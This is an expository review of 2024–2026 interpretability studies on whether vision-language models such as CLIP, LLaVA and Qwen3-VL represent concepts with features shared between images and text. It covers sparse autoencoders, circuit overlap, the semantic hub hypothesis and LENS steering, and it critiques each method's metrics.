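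## Which concepts the modalities share inside a model, 2024 to 2026

Knockout and patching show which tokens carry information about a polar bear through a model, but not whether a picture of the animal and the words "polar bear" activate the same feature. A feature here is a direction in the model's activation space that corresponds to a concept.

A model can represent a concept such as a polar bear with one feature that both photos and sentences activate, or with two linked features, one for each modality, that are both active when a photo has a matching caption. In CLIP, only the angle between the two features' directions can link them, because a dot product is the only step that joins the modalities. If the photo and the caption each have an activation of 0.6, a shared feature adds 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to the similarity score. Two separate features add 0.18 if their directions have a cosine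 of 0.5, and 0.34 if the cosine is 0.95, which is almost as much as a shared feature adds. In a language model, the weights can also link the features, since a later layer can respond in the same way to two unrelated directions.

### Sparse autoencoders and the modality score

A sparse autoencoder searches for features without labels. Researchers save vectors from a trained model and then train a small separate network on them:

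1. For a vector x, compute a score for each of several thousand candidate features, s = xW + b.
2. Keep only the largest scores and set the rest to zero. The result is a list of activations z.
3. Rebuild the vector as a weighted sum of the features' directions, x̂ = Σ z_i d_i.
4. Adjust W, b and the directions d to reduce the squared distance between x and x̂.

The set of directions is called a dictionary. Only a few features can be active at once, so each has to represent something that recurs in the data. Researchers interpret a feature from the inputs that activate it most.

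Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP, two similar dual encoders (SigLIP and SigLIP 2) and AIMv2, which generates its output step by step. They used 600,000 vectors from COCO photos and captions, and gave each feature a modality score:

modality score = average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on texts)

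A feature whose activation averages 0.06 on photos and 0.02 on captions scores 0.75. A score near 1 means the feature activates almost only on images, a score near 0 means almost only on text, and 0.5 means equally on both.

The score also depends on how often people mention what a photo shows. If half of all photos contain sky but only 5 per cent of captions mention it, a perfectly shared "sky" feature scores 0.5 / 0.55 = 0.91. Conversely, a feature that responds to photos of bears and to sentences about tax could score exactly 0.5, as if it represented one shared concept.

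### Mostly separate features

In all four models, the modality scores clustered at 0 and 1. Nearly all of the total activation came from features that respond almost exclusively to one modality.

The most active features were also the most reproducible. In SigLIP 2, 512 of the 4,096 features accounted for about 99 per cent of the activation. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders from different random starts and matched their features, the average similarity was 0.16 for all features but 0.92 for the top 512. The numbers of image and text features rose and fell with each modality's share of the training data, which ranged from five images per text to five texts per image. A count of image-only features therefore partly reflects the researchers' choice of data, although the most active features stayed much the same.

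When the researchers used the direction of each single-modality feature to classify inputs as images or texts, many did little better than guessing. They attribute this to step 2 of the autoencoder. Suppose a feature needs a score of 0.30 to stay active, and photos of polar bears score 0.32 while captions about them score 0.28. The feature is then active for every such photo and no such caption, so its modality score is 1 even though the photo and caption scores differ by only 0.04.

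A bridge score was computed for every pair of features to find links between them. The score multiplies the two features' average joint activation on matching photos and captions by the cosine similarity of their directions. One visual feature for surfboards, for instance, was linked to a cluster of related text features.

The bridge scores of all feature pairs add up to the average similarity of the rebuilt photos and captions. Scores for a feature paired with itself measure sharing, and the rest measure links between different features, so comparing the two sums would show which contributes more to the similarity. But two features can have a high bridge score without being linked in meaning. For example, if one is active for every photo and the other for every caption, both are active even when the photo and caption don't match.

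### A dictionary that favours sharing

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different dictionary. They assumed that a truly shared concept has the same average squared activation in both modalities. They trained the dictionary with a small added reward for giving a photo and its caption similar activations, which is stricter than the assumption because it compares matching pairs rather than averages. The "sky" feature would violate the assumption, since captions mention the sky much less often than photos show it.

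The researchers tested the method on synthetic data with known features. When the shared features had exactly the same direction in both modalities, the ordinary autoencoder mostly missed them, and its activations matched the true pattern with an accuracy of only 0.29. The reward raised this to 0.52, still far from full recovery. When the directions differed between modalities, accuracy was about 0.82 with or without the reward, so the reward did not appear to create false shared features. This is good evidence that an ordinary autoencoder can underestimate sharing.

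In six dual encoders, Dhimoïla and colleagues found that shared features carry the entire signal that aligns images with text, while single-modality features account for the modality gap. Removing the single-modality features closed the gap without lowering performance, so links between those features can't be essential in this dictionary. The links may still be essential in Papadimitriou and colleagues' dictionary, where the same information may be distributed differently. The reward doesn't reduce reconstruction quality, so reconstruction quality can't determine which dictionary is right.

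Other methods assume that images and text share concepts. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) uses a fixed dictionary of one- and two-word phrases and describes each image as a sparse, nonnegative mix of them. Every concept has a verbal name, so the method can't discover an image-only feature.

Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VL-SAE*, used one encoder for both modalities but a separate decoder for each. The decoders can store what is typical of image or text vectors, which leaves the shared activations free to represent meaning. For a vector x and a feature's weight vector w, the activation before the weaker ones are set to zero is

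activation = 2 − √(2 − 2 cos(x, w))

The square root is the distance between the two vectors after scaling both to length 1. The activations of a photo and its caption can therefore differ by no more than this distance. This guarantee is weak for CLIP because its modality gap is 0.82, so a typical matching pair is at least that far apart, and activations range only from 0 to 2.

For each feature, Shen and colleagues collected the images and texts that activate it most and used CLIP to compare them. In a large OpenCLIP model, an ordinary autoencoder had an image-text similarity of 0.189 within a feature and 0.169 across features, compared with 0.213 and 0.115 for VL-SAE. For example, an ordinary autoencoder trained on both modalities merged "wire" and "summary tutorials" into one feature, which would count as shared even though its images and texts share no concept.

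The researchers also applied VL-SAE to LLaVA-1.5, after training an extra network to bring the model's image and text vectors closer together. In one example, the model described a photo of a kitchen and mentioned a microwave and a refrigerator that weren't there. The photo had activated features for ovens and stoves, while the text had activated features for the invented objects. When the researchers added the image's feature activations to those of the text, accuracy on one set of questions about whether an object is present rose from 82.9 to 87.1 per cent. Part of that gain probably comes from contrastive decoding, which they also used. An earlier method that used contrastive decoding reached 85.5 per cent. With Qwen-VL, VL-SAE beat that method by only 0.14 points on the same type of question.

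### The same task with an image or a text

Even if two inputs activate similar features, the model may process them with different components. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the components that Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B use for the same task in images and in text. The five tasks were counting (such as counting bananas in a picture of objects or in a list of words), arithmetic, spatial order, facts about people and landmarks, and sentiment.

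A circuit is a small set of attention heads and neurons that is enough to perform a task. The researchers ranked components with a form of attribution patching, kept the top-ranked ones, and replaced the activations of all the others with those from a prompt with a different answer. They chose the smallest circuit that preserved more than 80 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. On average, text circuits contained 7 per cent of the components and image circuits 15 per cent.

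They measured overlap by dividing the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one, and correcting for chance. The overlap averaged 18 per cent. They also tested function by putting part of one modality's circuit into the other's.

| Position in the prompt | Overlap between circuits | Effect of swapping that part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picture or list of words | Close to 0% | Performance falls to that of random components |
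| Question | 12% | Little loss |
| Last token | 38% | Little loss |

In the swaps, the text circuit's components for the question also work when the input is a picture, even though few of them belong to the image circuit. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that different components perform similar functions. If so, several sets of components may each be sufficient, and the ranking picks one set for text and another for images. Low overlap would then not mean that the model has a separate mechanism for each modality.

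Differences in size also lower the overlap score. If a text circuit had 7 components and an image circuit contained all of them plus 8 more, the overlap would be 47 per cent before the correction for chance. This probably matters less for the question and the last token, because image circuits are larger mainly due to the number of image tokens.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, proposed that a language model maps different kinds of input, including languages, code, images and sound, into a shared space in its middle layers. They expected this space to be partly readable through the model's main training language, usually English.

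Researchers measured the similarity between the vectors of 1,000 photos and those of their captions in LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, then subtracted the average similarity of mismatched pairs. Matching pairs were more similar. Recordings and their labels gave the same result in SALMONN, an audio-language model. Neither LLaVA nor Chameleon is explicitly trained to produce such similarity, so it must emerge from learning to predict tokens. But two linked features whose vectors are separated by a small angle could also produce it, so the test can't show that the model has one feature for both modalities.

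In a more specific test with plain colours, the word closest to an image patch in LLaVA's middle layers was the name of the patch's colour up to about 20 per cent of the time. That is far above chance when the word could be any in the vocabulary.

Wu and colleagues also gave Chameleon images with two colours and replaced the internal vectors of one colour's patches with the output vector for the name of a third colour. If inserting this vector only made the model more likely to output the third colour's name, it would also change the answer about the untouched colour. They report that the replacement reliably produced the intended answers. This shows that the model can use a word's vector in place of an image patch. It doesn't show that photos normally produce such vectors, and the test had only 48 combinations of four colours.

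### LENS

Sparse autoencoders describe every vector with the same set of directions. Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, argued that this can miss structure that exists only in part of the space. Their method, LENS (Local Explanation of Neighborhood Subspaces), divides the residual stream into thousands of overlapping regions. For region k, it describes a vector as

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

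where μ_k is the region's centre, the columns of W_k are the main directions in which its vectors vary, z is the position along them and ε is noise. Each region is a Gaussian cloud, dense at the centre and thinner further out. The main experiments used 8,192 regions with ten directions each.

Training adjusts the regions to make the observed vectors as probable as possible. The method can then calculate the probability that a vector came from each region. If region A's weighted density at a vector is 0.03, region B's is 0.01 and all others are zero, the probabilities are 75 per cent for A and 25 per cent for B. For counting, the method assigns each vector to its most probable region.

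The researchers collected equal numbers of vectors from the image and text tokens of captioned photos. They called a region mixed if each modality made up less than 80 per cent of its vectors.

| Model | Layer | Mixed regions | Share of all regions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| | 16 | 55 | 0.6% |
| | 29 | 472 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9 | 464 | 5.7% |
| | 18 | 61 | 0.7% |
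| | 27 | 128 | 1.5% |

Mixing increases with depth in LLaVA, but in Qwen3-VL it is highest in the earliest layer tested, then drops and partly recovers. Kachko and colleagues relate this to Qwen3-VL's design, which injects visual features into several early layers, whereas LLaVA receives them only at the input. The explanation is plausible but untested, since no experiment removed the injection. The two models also differ in training data and image encoder, and adding visual features to image tokens could make those tokens less similar to text.

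In one of Qwen3-VL's mixed regions, at layer 27, the most typical vectors come from pictures of polar bears and from captions that mention them. This nearly answers the polar bear question, but the two groups could still occupy different parts of the region, because each region has ten directions of its own. Another model wrote the regions' labels, and some are unconvincing. It labelled a LLaVA region "space exploration", but the region's texts include a tennis player and a pop artist "launching" something, so the region may respond partly to the word "launch".

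### Why the percentage is arbitrary

The share of mixed regions depends on how many regions are allowed. A single region would hold half image vectors and half text vectors, so 100 per cent of regions would be mixed. With one region per vector, no region would be mixed. Kachko and colleagues confirmed that fewer regions give a higher share, but LLaVA's share still increased with depth for every number of regions they tried.

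The counts also depend on the threshold, because a region with 79 per cent image vectors counts as mixed but one with 81 per cent does not. The researchers varied the threshold from 70 to 90 per cent, which changed the counts but preserved both models' patterns.

Sampling has a similar effect. Prompts usually contain many more image tokens than text tokens. At ten to one, a region that is evenly split in the balanced sample would be 91 per cent image and no longer count as mixed. Balanced sampling is sensible for finding overlap, but 5.7 per cent isn't the proportion of tokens that fall in mixed regions in normal use. The trends are more reliable than the percentages, although three layers per model show them only roughly.

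### Steering towards a region

To test whether regions affect the output, the researchers moved internal vectors towards a region's centre while the model processed its prompt:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ_k

With α = 0.5, the new vector lies halfway between the original and the centre. The researchers steered image tokens, text tokens or both, and used a plain grey picture whenever they steered image tokens. Another language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on how well it matched the region's label and from 0 to 2 on fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so 1 for the concept and 2 for fluency give 1.33. For each region, the researchers kept the best result over 15 values of α.

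The table gives median scores for LLaVA at layer 16. Difference in means adds a direction calculated from sentences with and without the concept.

| Steered tokens | Region dominated by | LENS | Difference in means | VL-SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image | Images | 1.26 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Text | Text | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Text | Images | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Forty people also rated 80 outputs. The median score was 1.64 for LENS, 1.43 for naming the concept in the prompt, and about 0.3 for each of the other two methods. Choosing the best α raises scores, but the researchers also chose the best setting for the rival methods. They tested VL-SAE on its own concepts rather than those of LENS, so that comparison is less direct.

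Steering also worked across modalities. At LLaVA's layer 8, steering image tokens towards text-dominated regions scored 1.24, almost as high as the 1.31 for image-dominated regions. This is evidence that later layers can use a text-like vector at an image position, as in the colour experiment. The result doesn't extend to mixed regions, because the researchers steered only towards regions dominated by one modality, and layer 8 had no mixed ones.

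In the late layers, steering was much less reliable, and steering image tokens alone largely failed in both models. Yet LLaVA has the most mixed regions at layer 29.

### Similar vectors and the flow of information

Counts of mixed regions, modality scores and similarities describe where vectors lie, but they can't show where one modality influences the other. Attention transforms vectors as it moves them, so information can pass between tokens in completely different regions. Two tokens can also have nearly the same vector without exchanging any information.

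LLaVA-1.5-7B seems to show both integration in the early to middle layers and late mixing, so the two are compatible. In the layer-skipping experiments, it was most sensitive to losing image processing around layer 8, where LENS finds no mixed regions. By layer 29, where mixing is greatest, image tokens have little effect on the answer. The late similarity may arise because the last layers prepare every token's vector, including those at image positions, for predicting words.

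Palacios and colleagues did find the closest alignment in the middle layers, but they compared different vectors. They gave models the same question with either a photo or a caption describing it, and recorded the vector of the last token, which can contain information from the whole prompt. For each photo prompt, they found the most similar other photo prompt and checked how it ranked among the neighbours of the matching caption prompt. The score is twice the average rank divided by the number of prompts, so an average rank of 50 among 1,000 prompts gives 0.1. A score of 0 means close agreement and 1 means none. Agreement was strongest in layers 6 to 13 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, 8 to 13 of InternVL2-8B and 16 to 22 of OneVision-4B. The last token can therefore represent the same content in the same way for both modalities while the image patches remain distinct from words.

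Nikankin and colleagues compared the image tokens with the words of an equivalent text. As in LLaVA under LENS, the two were most similar in late layers, after the information had moved to later tokens. They suspected that this delay makes models less accurate on images than on text. To test this, they ran each model once, then ran it again with the image tokens' late-layer vectors copied into early layers. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32 per cent of the gap with text.

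The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on facts to 17.8 for Pixtral on sentiment, and the researchers chose the best pair of layers for each case. Copying late vectors back also gives the model more processing, which could help by itself. When the researchers did the same with text inputs, the gain was smaller in about 79 per cent of cases, so extra processing probably doesn't explain the whole gain.
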